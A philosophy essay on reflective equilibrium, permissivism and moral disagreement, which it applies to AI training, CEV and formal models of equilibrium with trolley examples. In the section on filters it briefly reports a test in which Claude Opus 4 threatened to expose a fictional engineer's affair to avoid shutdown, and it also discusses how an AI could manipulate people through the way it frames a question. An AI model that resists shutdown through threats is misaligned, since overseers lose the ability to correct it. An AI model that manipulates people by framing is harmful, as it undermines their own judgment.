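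Roger White's *Epistemic Permissiveness* (2005) argues against permissivism in a way that bears directly on machines with adjustable values. Suppose the evidence permits someone either to believe a claim or to disbelieve it. One pill would make her believe it, and another would make her disbelieve it. She can either examine the evidence or take one of the pills at random. Either way, she will end up with an attitude that the evidence permits. If reasoning has no other advantage, taking a pill seems just as good a way of getting to the truth, and much quicker. White thinks this is absurd and concludes that the evidence could not have permitted both attitudes.

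White was not writing about AI, but his argument easily applies to it. Imagine a developer who has two sets of training data, one that will lead a model to start from the irrelevance of distance and one that will lead it to start from the permissibility of ordinary spending. She tosses a coin to choose between them. The model then reasons carefully and arrives at the demanding system, but if the coin had landed the other way, it would have reasoned just as carefully and arrived at the nearness system. In effect, the model has taken one of White's pills *and* examined the evidence, and the pill determined the result. Learning about the coin toss might well give the model reason to question its conclusion.

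### Relying on one's own standards

Schoenfield answers White by explaining what makes different attitudes rational for different people. She thinks each person has *epistemic standards*, which determine how confident to be given a body of evidence, and that more than one set of standards is reasonable. Having standards, in her sense, partly means trusting them to lead to the truth. Someone who weighs the evidence by her own standards and becomes an atheist can admit that a theist is equally rational and still think her own standards are more likely to get the answer right.

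This gives her a reason to refuse the pill. If the pill changed her belief but not her standards, she might end up with a belief that fails them. If it changed her standards too, her new belief would fit the new standards, but those are less reliable by the standards she holds now. The two options look equally good only to someone who has set all standards aside, and nobody deciding what to believe has done that.

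Ye (2019) reports the obvious objection that the arbitrariness has only moved from beliefs to standards. Schoenfield replies that defenders of uniqueness are no better off. They think one set of standards is uniquely rational, but they can't show that it is theirs without relying on their own standards. That is fair, but a defender of uniqueness, unlike a permissivist, doesn't concede that a rival set of standards is just as rational as her own. She can say that she has probably reasoned rationally and that rational beliefs tend to be true. Schoenfield acknowledges that a permissivist can't say this where both answers are rational. The permissivist has to rely instead on the particular arguments and how they strike her.

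Schoenfield then asks what people should do when they learn that an irrelevant influence produced their belief. In one of her cases, a logic student solves a problem and learns that his teacher may have drugged him with something that nearly always causes mistakes. He should clearly lose confidence. In another, a woman believes in God and learns that she would have rejected the same arguments if she had grown up elsewhere. Schoenfield assumes for the sake of argument that both belief and disbelief are rational in the woman's case. She compares two principles that might explain why the student should lose confidence:

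- A person should lose confidence if, setting aside her reasoning on the question, there is a significant chance that the belief she would reach is *irrational*.
- A person should lose confidence if, setting aside her reasoning on the question, there is a significant chance that the belief she would reach is *false*.

Both principles give the right answer about the drug, but they disagree about the believer. The first doesn't require her to lose confidence, because either of her possible upbringings would have given her a rational belief. The second does, because once she ignores all her reasoning about God, she has no grounds for thinking her community got it right.

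Schoenfield rejects the second principle because it would also require a perfectly rational man who thinks about God alone in a cave, without any outside influence, to give up his belief. If he knows that the evidence permits either answer, then before he starts thinking he has no reason to expect to choose the true one. The principle would therefore require everyone to give up every belief of this kind, whatever its origin, and permissivism would be false. Someone who finds the second principle more obvious than permissivism can accept that conclusion, and White's sympathizers probably will. Schoenfield's argument shows that a permissivist need not worry about irrelevant influences, but it can't by itself persuade someone who doubts permissivism because of them.

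Schoenfield advises against taking the pill, but also against worrying about having taken it. She explains the apparent inconsistency by saying that a person judges at each time by the standards she has then.

### An AI that knows its developer chose its standards

Schoenfield does not discuss AI either. On her principles, a developer's choice of standards does not by itself undermine a model's conclusions. Parents and teachers choose a good deal for children, and even a coin toss between two reasonable sets of standards guarantees the model a reasonable set. What else the developer might have chosen matters much more. If the developer could easily have installed standards that favour the company's products, or that approve of random killing, then the model should think, before looking at its own moral reasoning, that this reasoning has a significant chance of being irrational. It is then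 in the position of the drugged student. It can't remove this doubt by checking whether its conclusions are sensible, because it would be using the standards in doubt.

Evidence about how the developer made the choice could help, such as evidence that she consulted widely, published her reasons and tested for standards that nobody could defend. The model would have to judge this evidence by some set of standards, but a person who looks into her own upbringing has to do the same.

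The timing of the influence may matter too. Schoenfield is less sure about a case from G. A. Cohen's own life. As a student at Oxford, Cohen came to accept a philosophical distinction, and he realized that he would have come to reject it at Harvard. He already had standards when he arrived at Oxford, and his new belief may have clashed with them in ways he hadn't noticed, which would have made it irrational. Beliefs from early childhood are less likely to have this problem, because a person builds so many other beliefs around them.

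Developers usually train a language model on a large body of text and then adjust its behaviour, including many of its moral judgments, in later training. A judgment added in later training seems similar to the one from Oxford, and might conflict with much of what the model absorbed before. But the text comes from millions of authors who disagree about ethics, so it is doubtful that the model already has a single set of moral standards for later training to violate. If it doesn't, later training is more like an upbringing than like the Oxford case.

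The reply is hardest to apply to the sort of AI that creates the worry about rival equilibria, one that will build the demanding system for one user and the nearness system for the next. Schoenfield's thinker may rely on her standards because she has them and trusts them. An AI that trusts whichever standards its latest user supplies has no settled position from which one system looks more likely to be true. A different AI might have its own standards and put them aside when a user asks, as a debating coach does. It could then use the reply, but we couldn't tell from the two systems it builds on request which one it would accept.

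Even where an AI may rely on its own standards, users need not adopt them. Schoenfield imagines an atheist who regards theism as equally rational. She thinks her local priest knows far more about the Bible than she does, but she does not defer to him about whether Jesus performed miracles, because he weighs evidence differently. By the same reasoning, a user who thinks people should help those near them first has no reason to adopt an AI's contrary conclusion just because the AI knows more and reasons well. The user should defer only if the AI also shares her way of weighing moral considerations. The AI's arguments may still persuade her on their merits.

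### When justified equilibria recommend incompatible acts

Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, stresses that conclusions about what we should do ideally lead to action, while scientific conclusions need not. Palaeontologists can leave the question of the dinosaurs open for another century, but someone with money in the bank has to do something with it, even if that means leaving it there.

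Suppose a mother has saved enough to pay for her daughter's university education. Under the demanding system, she must send the money overseas, where it would save several lives, but under a version of the nearness system with strong duties to family, she must spend it on her daughter instead.

If the mother has settled in one of these equilibria, pluralists say she should act on it. Schoenfield's argument supports them, since learning that the other system is also justified gives her no reason to lose much confidence in her own. Street would say that the mother should do what follows from her own values, and that there is no further question about whether they are the right ones. Pluralism adds only that she should not think someone unreasonable just for choosing differently. If she agrees with Lewis, she may still think that person is doing something wrong.

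The answer fails if the mother hasn't settled in either equilibrium. She may have started with all three judgments about aid and found two ways to resolve the conflict among them that strike her as equally good. Knowing that either system would be justified for her does not help her choose between them, and a pluralist might have to tell her to pick one, perhaps at random. That is close to taking White's pill. Schoenfield refused the pill because it might conflict with the standards a person already has, but the mother's standards don't favour either result.

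She might look instead for an act that both systems allow. This works in the original dispute about restaurant meals, because the demanding system requires her to give and the nearness system allows it. But under this policy she must always follow whichever system is strictest. Anyone with a capable AI could add to her obligations by producing a coherent system that forbids something new, provided that it met the pluralist's other conditions. In the case of the university fees, the policy doesn't work at all, because each system forbids what the other requires.

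The mother could also treat the choice as a gamble. She could assign each system a probability of being true, estimate how bad it would be to violate each, and choose the act with the smaller expected wrong. If she thought the systems equally likely, and failing to save several lives much worse than failing her daughter, she would send the money overseas. But on the nearness system, betraying one's own child might be worse than failing any number of strangers, and it is not clear what common scale she could use to compare wrongs across the two systems. She also cannot infer how probable a system is from the fact that it is justified. On a constructivist view, there is also much less to be uncertain about. She could be unsure what follows from her own values, but if they leave the matter open, there is no answer to assign a probability to.

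Joint decisions are even harder, because one person's equilibrium can't settle what two people do. Suppose two trustees of a charity have reached opposite views about whether we owe less to people who are far away. Each can admit that the other's view is justified and still want the whole budget spent her way. They could divide the money or take turns, but either arrangement needs a principle of fairness that both accept, and pluralism about justification doesn't provide one.

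An AI that only gives advice can avoid part of this problem by telling a user which starting judgment its recommendation depends on. If the same AI manages the charity's budget, it has to act on some set of standards, and whoever chooses them decides which strangers get help. A pluralist can tell the developer that several choices would be justified, but the developer will have to use her own moral judgments to choose among them.

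## The case that wider reflection narrows the disagreement

Real moral disagreements are rarely between people who have finished reflecting. Most people who argue about aid to distant strangers have tried a few principles on a few dozen cases, without working out what they think about property, family, the causes of poverty or the reliability of their own reactions. Pluralists, by contrast, usually describe rival equilibria as finished. Lewis's two philosophers have considered every argument, and the mother with the university fees knows exactly what each system of aid requires. A defender of reflective equilibrium can therefore say that actual rival equilibria are often just unfinished, and that some would not survive further reflection.

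The more a moral system has to fit, the fewer systems should be able to do it. A crossword solver can often fill one corner in several ways, but each crossing word rules some of them out. Similarly, a principle about aid has to fit judgments about rescue, promises, inheritance and punishment, as well as the findings of psychology and economics.

A weakness of the crossword comparison is that whoever set the crossword made sure it has exactly one solution, and nobody has done that for ethics. Whether wider reflection narrows a disagreement depends on what people add. Someone who adds a theory of property to her views about aid has one more constraint on her views, but she also has to choose that theory, and her opponent may choose a different one.

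### Filters on the starting judgments

Rawls admits only judgments that a person makes calmly, confidently and without standing to gain. According to Brophy's *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025), Norman Daniels, who did much to develop wide reflective equilibrium after Rawls, also asks that the person have time to reflect and be aware of the relevant facts.

These conditions would remove many judgments from the dispute about aid. The confidence condition excludes hesitant judgments, such as a guess that someone with a mortgage should give four per cent of her income. The condition about facts excludes judgments based on the belief that no donation ever reaches anybody. The calmness condition excludes what a traveller thinks an hour after leaving a refugee camp, and what a taxpayer thinks on opening a large bill. But the judgments central to the dispute would survive, because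 one calm, well-informed person can be quite sure that distance is irrelevant while another is quite sure that restaurant meals are permissible.

The rule about stakes gives odd results here, because it counts against both people with money to spare and the parents of the child overseas. A strict rule would exclude both and leave the question to people who could neither give nor receive help, if there are any. McPherson, who takes the point from Kelly and McGrath, objects that the rule requires us to discount oppressed people's judgments about oppression. Oppressed people have a stake in the matter and often know more about it than anyone else. A better rule would exclude a judgment only when the stake has distorted it, but to apply it we would already need some idea of which judgments are distorted.

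According to Baumberger and Brun, Elgin admits every commitment a person starts with and expects adjustment to weed out the flimsy ones. She therefore doesn't have to say what counts as a considered judgment. But each side then begins with everything it believes, so any narrowing of the disagreement has to happen during adjustment.

### Can the filters apply to a language model?

Suppose a language model answers that distance makes no difference to what we owe people. A researcher could measure its confidence by asking it for a percentage, reading off the probability it assigns to that answer, or putting the question in fifty different wordings and counting how often the answer changes. These measures may give different results. A model could report that it is 95 per cent sure and then reverse its answer when the question mentions a family holiday. Rawls wanted judgments that a person affirms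 stably, so the test with fifty wordings is probably closest to what he had in mind.

Calm has no obvious equivalent in a model. Rawls excluded judgments made in fear or anger because people in those states make mistakes, so for a model we might exclude answers given in conditions known to make its answers worse. A user who keeps insisting on one answer may create such conditions. Brophy treats red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, as a search for them. He also suggests that a lack of emotion may protect a model from some kinds of partiality, though it limits how well the model can simulate empathy.

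A model has no savings or holidays to give up, which might seem to make it an ideal judge of the duty to aid. Its impartiality on other subjects is less clear. Brophy describes a test by the AI company Anthropic in which its model Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a fictional engineer's affair to avoid being shut down. The model acted as if it had something to lose, whether or not it did, which is a reason to be careful with its judgments about shutting down AI systems. Developers also have a stake, since a company with well-off customers has a commercial reason to prefer a model that doesn't tell them to give away their savings.

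It is also unclear whose judgments these are. In Brophy's comparison, the text a model first learns from corresponds to unfiltered moral reactions. The later data, in which people write good answers or rank the model's answers, correspond to considered judgments because people have partly filtered them. He says the model's outputs are not beliefs and the designers do the actual reflecting. On this account, Rawls's conditions apply to the people who supplied the data. But a person ranking two answers about charity may be in a hurry, may never have thought about the subject, and may prefer the answer that makes her feel better about her own spending. Developers could give her more time and information, but they would still be collecting her preferences between answers, which may differ from her judgments about what people owe each other.

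The filters are more useful against systems that an AI builds to order. If a user types in a starting judgment that she doesn't hold, nobody has made that judgment calmly and confidently. The AI may build a coherent system from it, but the system doesn't rest on anyone's considered judgments. The filters therefore rule out many of the strange systems that an AI could produce, but not the demanding system or the nearness system, because many people sincerely hold the judgments they start from.

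### Background theories

Daniels takes the background views in a wide equilibrium to be *background theories*, such as a theory of the person, a theory of fair procedures and a general theory of society. He adds an *independence constraint*. Brophy explains that under this constraint, the evidence for these theories must be largely independent of the moral judgments and principles they help to assess. Without it, someone could choose a theory because it agreed with her moral judgments and then count the agreement as support for them.

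Economists might find that saving a life overseas costs fifty times the price of the passer-by's clothes. That would change how much the demanding system requires of people, but it wouldn't settle whether distance matters. Even if all aid turned out to be useless, the two sides could agree that nobody has to donate and still disagree about whether people would have to if donations worked.

A theory of the person bears more directly on the dispute. If it holds that a human life goes badly without room for projects of one's own, it counts against giving to the point of hardship. But someone may accept the theory partly because she already thinks people may spend money on their own projects, in which case it fails the independence constraint. This difficulty seems to be general, because theories that would settle the moral dispute tend to depend on one side's moral judgments.

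Background theories, such as those in psychology, can narrow a disagreement when the opponents share a moral judgment that connects the evidence to the dispute. For example, experiments might show that people's sense of obligation depends on how vividly they picture a victim, and that distance makes no difference once vividness is held constant. This evidence would not rely on any view about aid. Using it against the view that nearness affects what we owe would also require the moral judgment that vividness is irrelevant, which people on both sides are likely to accept. A defender of nearness would then have to find other support for the principle.

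McPherson reports that Joshua Greene uses psychological research to argue that characteristically *deontological* judgments, which forbid or require acts for reasons other than their results, are rationalizations after the fact. If Greene is right, the nearness system may lose much of its support at once. McPherson thinks the argument is unsound but grants that it is reasonable, so anyone seeking wide equilibrium has to consider it. Two people may consider it carefully and still disagree about whether it works.

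Opponents can also defend different background theories. Baumberger and Brun explain that an inquirer treats the background as having some justification of its own while she works on something else, but it remains open to revision and ultimately needs a reflective equilibrium too. If two people's theories of the person are each coherent, the original problem now applies to those theories.

### Credibility that does not come from coherence

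Baumberger and Brun require that enough of a person's final commitments have some credibility independent of their coherence. They intend this to answer the charge that coherence creates justification out of nothing. This credibility can, in their view, come from observation, intuition, testimony or background theories.

They distinguish it from the credibility a judgment had at the start. A person can gain credible commitments along the way and lose ones she began with. Suppose a man who holds the nearness system spends a month working in a clinic overseas. He may come home with a firm new judgment that the patients' claims on him did not shrink when he left. The judgment did not come from his principles, and it now counts against them. His starting judgment may also lose whatever credibility it had if he learns that his confidence in it rested on a statistic he had misremembered.

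Baumberger and Brun add that a finished position must respect the commitments that went into it. A person may give any of them up, but she must be able to explain why, and the result must still be recognizably about the same subject. A theory on which hurting people for enjoyment was good would no longer be about morality. The very simple principle that nobody owes anybody anything also has difficulty meeting this condition. It permits restaurant meals and makes distance irrelevant, but it also permits the passer-by to leave the child to drown, and its defender would have to explain why almost everyone thinks that is wrong.

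The same account helps in judging large systems built by an AI. Suppose an AI derives verdicts on ten thousand cases from a principle about nearness, and every verdict fits the principle. Baumberger and Brun call a commitment *purely inferential* if a person adopts it only because it follows from her theory, and they do not count such commitments as evidence that the position is still about its original subject. The ten thousand verdicts likewise should not count as support for the principle, since they were bound to fit it. The principle's support depends on how many of them someone would have accepted without it.

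Both systems of aid can meet these conditions. Many people find it obvious that distance is irrelevant, and even more find it obvious that eating at a restaurant is permissible. Each side can explain why the judgment it rejects seemed true. Baumberger and Brun leave open how much independent credibility is enough, and a stricter standard might favour one side. For example, we might trust intuitions about general principles more than intuitions about cases, or the reverse, but the two sides already disagreed about how to weigh these.

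### Disagreement as a reason to reopen an equilibrium

T. M. Scanlon and Folke Tersman argue that learning of a disagreement is itself a reason to reconsider an equilibrium. Suppose a woman has settled on the demanding system and then learns that a friend, who is as careful and well informed as she is, has settled on the nearness system. Until now she believed that careful reflection was a good guide to what people owe each other. That belief is hard to reconcile with the fact that careful reflection led her friend to the opposite conclusion. Until she can explain the disagreement, her beliefs are not in wide equilibrium.

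Looking for the explanation may bring the two closer together. If they go through their reasoning step by step, they might find that he has never thought about the man who can save a distant child by pressing a button, and that she has never asked what the demanding system would do to a giver's own children. Either may then revise part of their view. Even if neither does, both may become less confident, and someone who is only 60 per cent sure of the demanding system may find it easier to compromise with her opponent.

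But both could reach equilibrium again and still disagree, since each can already explain away the judgment the other relies on. A permissivist like Schoenfield would add that the woman needn't find fault in her friend, because his standards may be reasonable too.

An AI can produce a rival system that nobody believes. Such a system doesn't raise the same question about why careful people disagree, because no careful person has vouched for it. But wide equilibrium requires a person to consider rival theories, whatever their source. If the woman studies the AI's version of the nearness system for a year and finds no flaw, she has learned that her evidence favors her own system over the rival less than she thought. A capable AI could unsettle people's equilibria in this way much faster than they can restore them.

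### McPherson's argument against repairs

McPherson thinks that widening the method makes it less useful. He argues that a plausible theory of moral method should also answer doubts about whether moral inquiry can succeed at all and settle disputes about how to conduct it, such as whether to trust intuitions about outlandish cases.

He argues that Rawls's method fails at the first job because Rawls uses it mainly to describe people's moral outlooks and puts off asking whether any of them is correct. It fails at the second because anyone seeking wide equilibrium must consider all reasonable arguments, including arguments about method. Someone who accepts Greene's argument will throw out judgments that Rawls would have let in. We wanted to use the method to decide whether to throw them out, but it only requires us to consider the question.

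Wider reflection may not even correct bad reasoning. Some people expect a run of heads to make tails more likely and go on expecting it after hearing why they are wrong, so McPherson thinks the mistake could survive in a wide equilibrium. He also imagines Joe, who notices a conflict in his views about capital punishment, responds by forming a new belief about the moral value of art, and thinks this response is reasonable. If Joe is steadily disposed to reason this way, Rawls's method gives no grounds for objecting.

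One of the three repairs McPherson considers is to require that the starting judgments and the revisions be *reasonable*, regardless of what the person is disposed to think. This deals with Joe's case. But nearly everyone who believes in moral inquiry already accepts this requirement, and they disagree about which judgments and revisions are reasonable. Kelly and McGrath's remedy, to start only from justified judgments, has the same problem.

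Scanlon defends reflective equilibrium differently, by arguing that it has no real alternative. Since the method takes in every argument, it becomes "simply the truism" that we should assess all the views on their merits. McPherson answers that Scanlon doesn't really hold this, because Scanlon also says that the method rules out giving any one class of judgments a special standing from the start. A philosopher who does give a class of judgments that standing is therefore using another method.

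The last repair appeals to what is rational from a person's own point of view. McPherson imagines a woman called Hapless who thinks that suffering on a future Tuesday doesn't matter. She could make her views more coherent by her own standards, or she could switch to more sensible views for no reason she can recognize. The first change seems rational in a way the second does not, and reflective equilibrium appears to describe it. McPherson replies that this helps only people who already approve of the method. He imagines another person, Hopeless, who trusts his moral judgments most when they are unstable and were formed in conditions that encourage bias. By his own standards, Hopeless should avoid reflective equilibrium. McPherson adds that ethics is a shared inquiry, and that scientists don't have to accommodate a crank just because he is consistent.

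I think a defender's best reply begins by conceding part of this. Reflective equilibrium doesn't settle disputes about method in advance, and inquirers have to work through them one at a time. Scientists are often in the same position. When astronomers first argued about whether to trust telescopes, they had no general method for settling the matter, so they pointed telescopes at things they could check in other ways. Similarly, two people who disagree about whether distance matters morally can agree that vividness doesn't, and use that agreement to find out whether vividness has misled one of them.

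On this reply, whether the disagreement narrows depends on which arguments people find and what the opponents already share. The defender is then predicting that arguments exist that would narrow most moral disputes, and that people would accept them. McPherson could agree with this prediction and still say that the name "reflective equilibrium" adds nothing to it.

McPherson suggests starting instead by asking what moral thought is about and what moral inquiry is for. If the purpose of moral inquiry is to find principles that people can justify to each other, then a principle about nearness must be justifiable to the parents of the child overseas, which might count heavily against it. If the purpose is to discover facts that hold regardless of what anyone can justify, the parents' objection is only one more piece of evidence. People disagree about these questions too, and McPherson does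 not claim that either is easy.

### Agreement on part of the question

Rawls came to aim for less than full agreement. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he accepts that free people will keep holding incompatible but reasonable moral and religious doctrines, but he hopes they can still share a *political conception of justice*, which concerns the basic arrangements of society and does not presuppose any one doctrine. A Catholic and a utilitarian might both support freedom of conscience, for different reasons. Rawls calls this an *overlapping consensus*. It is more stable than a truce, which the stronger side may break when the balance of power shifts. If all citizens have reached wide equilibrium and accept the same political conception, Rawls calls this *full* reflective equilibrium.

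Both sides of the aid dispute could agree in this way on a tax of one per cent of income for overseas aid. The demanding system supports the tax because it saves lives, though that system requires much more. The nearness system supports it as the modest share that people owe to those far away. The agreement would settle what the government should do, at least for now, but not whether the mother should spend her savings on her daughter.

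Rawls shows that such a consensus is possible but doesn't try to show that it would form. He also assumes that each doctrine must positively support the political conception. Lohse tests this assumption in a computer simulation, using a formal model of reflective equilibrium that Claus Beisbart and colleagues published in 2021.

A simulated citizen has a set of commitments and a theory, and changes them one sentence at a time to raise a score. The score has three parts:

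- how well the theory accounts for the commitments (35 per cent of the weight);
- how much the theory implies from how few principles (55 per cent);
- how close the commitments stay to the ones the citizen started with (10 per cent).

Each simulated debate has seventeen sentences and their negations. Four of the sentences are general moral doctrines, twelve are everyday moral judgments, and one is a political conception. Each doctrine is equally likely to imply an everyday judgment, contradict it, or have no bearing on it. Each citizen starts with only everyday judgments and stops when no single change would improve the score.

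Lohse tested 70 combinations of logical links between the four doctrines and the political conception. For each combination, Lohse generated 100 random debates with 10 random starting points each, for a total of 70,000 runs. On average, citizens ended up accepting the political conception in 34.7 per cent of runs. The figure was 74.5 per cent when all four doctrines implied it, and zero when all four contradicted it or when none had any bearing on it.

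These results fit Rawls's assumption, but the zero result for doctrines with no bearing on political conceptions follows almost directly from the model's design. The citizens start with no political judgments, so they have no reason to accept a political conception unless a doctrine gives them one. Lohse recognizes this and proposes adding political judgments to the model. Real people often have firm views about free speech or taxes that they never derived from a general doctrine, so these neutral doctrines may do less harm in real societies.

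Even 74.5 per cent is only the chance that one citizen accepts the conception. If ten citizens reached their conclusions independently, all ten would accept it only about 5 per cent of the time. Citizens in the same debate face the same arguments, so their conclusions aren't independent, and the true figure could be much higher. But each debate contains only one political conception, and people choosing among several would probably find it harder to agree.

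### AI proposals that rely on convergence

An early proposal for controlling a very powerful AI depended on how far people's considered wishes would agree. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) suggested that such an AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more the people they wished to be. In its first example, a man called Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky extends this reasoning to mistakes about what kind of person to become. The result resembles a wide reflective equilibrium that a machine works out on everyone's behalf, though it includes wishes and personal growth as well as moral beliefs.

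Yudkowsky did not assume that people would converge on everything. He used *spread* for uncertainty about what a person would come to want, and *muddle* for wishes that contradict themselves. The AI was to act only where many people's extrapolated wishes agreed strongly, without strong opposition. Strength and clarity counted as well as numbers, so a strong and clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60 per cent. Where the extrapolations diverged, the AI was to leave options open. It needed less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, and if humanity's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, it was to stop and fail safely.

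Such an AI would presumably pull the child out of the pond. If people's wishes about distant strangers still diverged after extrapolation, it would leave that question to them. But some distant children would die while it waited. Someone who holds the demanding system would think the AI had acted as if the nearness system were true. Leaving options open is sensible when people can decide later without much loss, but it is less neutral when one side objects to the delay itself.

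LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists the possibility that human values don't converge as one of the proposal's main problems. That problem remains, although the article notes that Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he published it.

Brophy argues that developers of present-day language models already do something like wide reflective equilibrium when they train a model, test it, find bad behaviour and train it again. His main example is Constitutional AI, Anthropic's technique of training a model to criticize and revise its answers according to a written list of principles. He complains that the principles stay fixed while the behaviour changes to fit them. In real reflective equilibrium, a bad result in a particular case can also show that a principle is wrong. He therefore proposes scoring a model for conflicts among its judgments, its principles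 and the relevant background theories. If conflicts persisted, people would review the principles.

Brophy admits that different versions of this process might produce incompatible models, each "aligned". He replies that we can compare equilibria by their explanatory power, scope, simplicity and fit with the facts, as scientists compare theories. These criteria would rule out some poor systems. They help less with the duty to aid, because the more demanding system is simpler but the system that gives weight to nearness keeps more of our judgments. Scoring systems on conflicts would not help either, since both could score well. Brophy also suggests treating consequentialist and deontological frameworks as separate equilibria, and he proposes plural constitutions, democratic deliberation and a search for overlapping consensus. These are mostly ways of managing several equilibria, and they would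 be useful even if wider reflection never reduced the number.

Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* gives three reasons for optimism that AI could help with this work: philosophy needs no experiments and so could go quickly, very capable AIs could devise ways of making other AIs good at it, and AIs could plausibly imitate whatever enables humans to know philosophical truths. If so, AIs could finish many of the equilibria that people have left unfinished, but they might also finish the rival ones. The third reason helps little when people disagree about who has the knowledge to be imitated.

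Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, sets a goal that requires less convergence in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026). He wants AIs to extend human concepts to new situations in ways that humans would endorse on reflection, and he does not assume that there is one correct way. People who ask whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments, for example, might extend their existing moral practices in several directions, and still care a great deal that an AI extends them as they would. He expects advanced AIs to become capable of this sort of philosophy by default, and worries more about whether they will be disposed to do it.

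Carlsmith recognizes that different humans might reflect differently. He compares "whose version of philosophy?" with the familiar question of whose wishes an AI should follow, and leaves both open. Leaving them open is reasonable for his purpose, because an AI can serve a particular person or group without everyone agreeing. He also thinks that many philosophical mistakes do limited damage, and that an AI that is unsure can often ask. One reader replied that it might be a mistake to include reflective equilibrium in the definition of human-like philosophy, given the objections of critics like Singer. Carlsmith says only that philosophers typically work this way.

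Asking becomes harder when the answer depends on how the AI asks. Carlsmith imagines an AI that can predict how a person's answer will change with the way it presents a question. He uses the example to explain why it may be hard for a very capable AI to avoid manipulating people, but it is also a problem for any appeal to what a person would endorse on reflection. Suppose the mother asks such an AI to help her think about the university fees, and it foresees that she will reach the demanding system if they begin with the pond and the nearness system if they begin with her daughter. Either way, she will have considered the same arguments and will endorse the result. The AI has to begin somewhere, and the way it asks her where to begin could also affect her answer.

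## How many equilibria the method allows in computer models

The mother in the last example can reflect on the university fees only once. If she starts with the pond, nobody will learn where she would have ended up had she started with her daughter. Once someone has turned reflective equilibrium into exact rules, a computer program can repeat the reflection from as many starting points as its author likes. Philosophers have written such rules in two different ways since 2021. Their simulated reasoners have very few beliefs and never talk to each other, but we can count the equilibria they reach.

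### A score for a set of beliefs

*Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) sets out the model that Lohse later used to study political agreement. In this model, a topic is a fixed list of sentences and their negations, together with the valid arguments that connect them. An agent has a set of *commitments*, C, which are the sentences she accepts, and a *theory*, T, which is a set of sentences from the same list that serve as her principles. Her initial commitments are C0. Her commitments may not include both a sentence and its negation, but they may conflict in less obvious ways. Her theory must be fully consistent.

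The agent looks for the highest score she can get:

Z(C, T | C0) = αA·A(C, T) + αS·S(T) + αF·F(C | C0)

The three α's are weights that add up to 1. The other terms, which can each be at most 1, are the three parts of the score in Lohse's study:

- *account*, A(C, T), or how well the theory fits the commitments. The agent gets a penalty of 1 for each commitment that her theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for each sentence that it implies but she has not accepted;
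- *systematicity*, S(T), or how much follows from how few principles;
- *faithfulness*, F(C | C0), or how much of her starting point she has kept. She gets a penalty of 1 for each starting commitment that she has dropped or reversed, and none for adding new ones.

For account and faithfulness, the program divides the total penalty by the number of sentences on the list (counting a sentence and its negation once), squares the result and subtracts the square from 1. For systematicity, it subtracts one from the number of principles, divides by the number of sentences that follow from the theory (including the principles themselves), and again squares the result and subtracts the square from 1.

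Account would be worth little without systematicity. Freivogel (2023) points out in *Virtuously Circular* that a theory can account for all of a person's beliefs by simply repeating them. Such a theory scores poorly on systematicity and would have a long description length, because it needs a separate principle for each belief.

The agent raises her score by alternating between two steps. She keeps her commitments fixed and chooses the theory that scores highest, then keeps that theory fixed and chooses the commitments that score highest. If several options tie and her current one is not among them, the program picks one at random. She stops at a *fixed point*, where neither step changes anything. Beisbart and colleagues prove that she always reaches one, because each change raises the score and there are only finitely many combinations of theory and commitments.

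A fixed point may not be the best state available, because the agent adjusts either her theory or her commitments at each step, never both. Beisbart and colleagues therefore reserve the term *full* equilibrium for a state that is at least as good as any other and in which the theory implies all of the agent's commitments and nothing else. This differs from Rawls's full reflective equilibrium, which concerns the citizens of a whole society.

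### Four sentences about killing one to save five

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, illustrates the model with four sentences based on Judith Jarvis Thomson's work on runaway trolleys:

- Judge: a judge must not have an innocent person executed to stop rioters from killing five hostages.
- Switch: a bystander may turn the trolley so that it kills one workman and not five.
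- Bridge: a bystander must not push a fat man in front of the trolley to save five workmen.
- No killing: a person must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone else.

The no-killing principle implies the judgments about the judge and the bridge, and contradicts the judgment about the switch. Suppose a woman accepts all three judgments and has not yet considered the principle. Freivogel assigns weights of 0.55 to account, 0.35 to systematicity and 0.10 to faithfulness, and reports the woman's final position. The intermediate scores follow from the formulas above.

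She first looks for a theory. If she adopts the no-killing principle alone, she gets a penalty of 1 for the switch and 0.3 for not yet having accepted the principle. Dividing 1.3 by four sentences gives 0.325, so account is 1 − 0.325², or about 0.894. Systematicity and faithfulness are both 1, and her total is 0.942. She could instead adopt her three judgments as separate principles. They fit her commitments almost perfectly, but systematicity falls to 0.75 and the total to 0.909, so she chooses the no-killing principle.

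Next she reconsiders her commitments. If she accepts the principle and reverses her judgment about the switch, faithfulness falls to 0.9375, but account rises to 1 and the total rises to 0.994. No other set of commitments scores higher, so she stops there. This is a full equilibrium in which she believes the bystander may not turn the trolley.

Her result depends partly on the weights. With weights of 0.55, 0.05 and 0.40, which make faithfulness much more important than systematicity, she would keep all three judgments and reject the no-killing principle. Beisbart and colleagues do not claim to know the right weights. The weights might be part of the method, depend on the topic or be up to the person reflecting. If they are up to the person, the method would give less specific advice and might look arbitrary.

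Freivogel does not vary the starting judgments in this example, but we can do so using the same formulas. Suppose a second woman shares the first woman's views about the judge and the bridge but starts by thinking that the bystander may *not* turn the trolley. She also adopts the no-killing principle and ends in exactly the same state, so reflection removes their initial disagreement about the switch.

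A different change has a less tidy result. Suppose that a man agrees with the first woman about the judge and the switch but thinks that the bystander *may* push the man off the bridge. The no-killing principle now contradicts two of his three judgments. No state scores higher than 0.975, and four full equilibria tie at that score:

| His only principle | Everything he accepts | His view of the no-killing principle |
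|---|---|---|
| No killing | The principle; no execution, no turning, no pushing | Accepts it |
| Turning the trolley is permissible | That, and the denial of the no-killing principle | Rejects it |
| Pushing the man is permissible | That, and the denial of the no-killing principle | Rejects it |
| The judge must not execute the innocent person | Only that | Has none |

In each of these states he has dropped or reversed two of his three starting judgments, which reduces faithfulness to 0.75. The other two terms are at their maximum.

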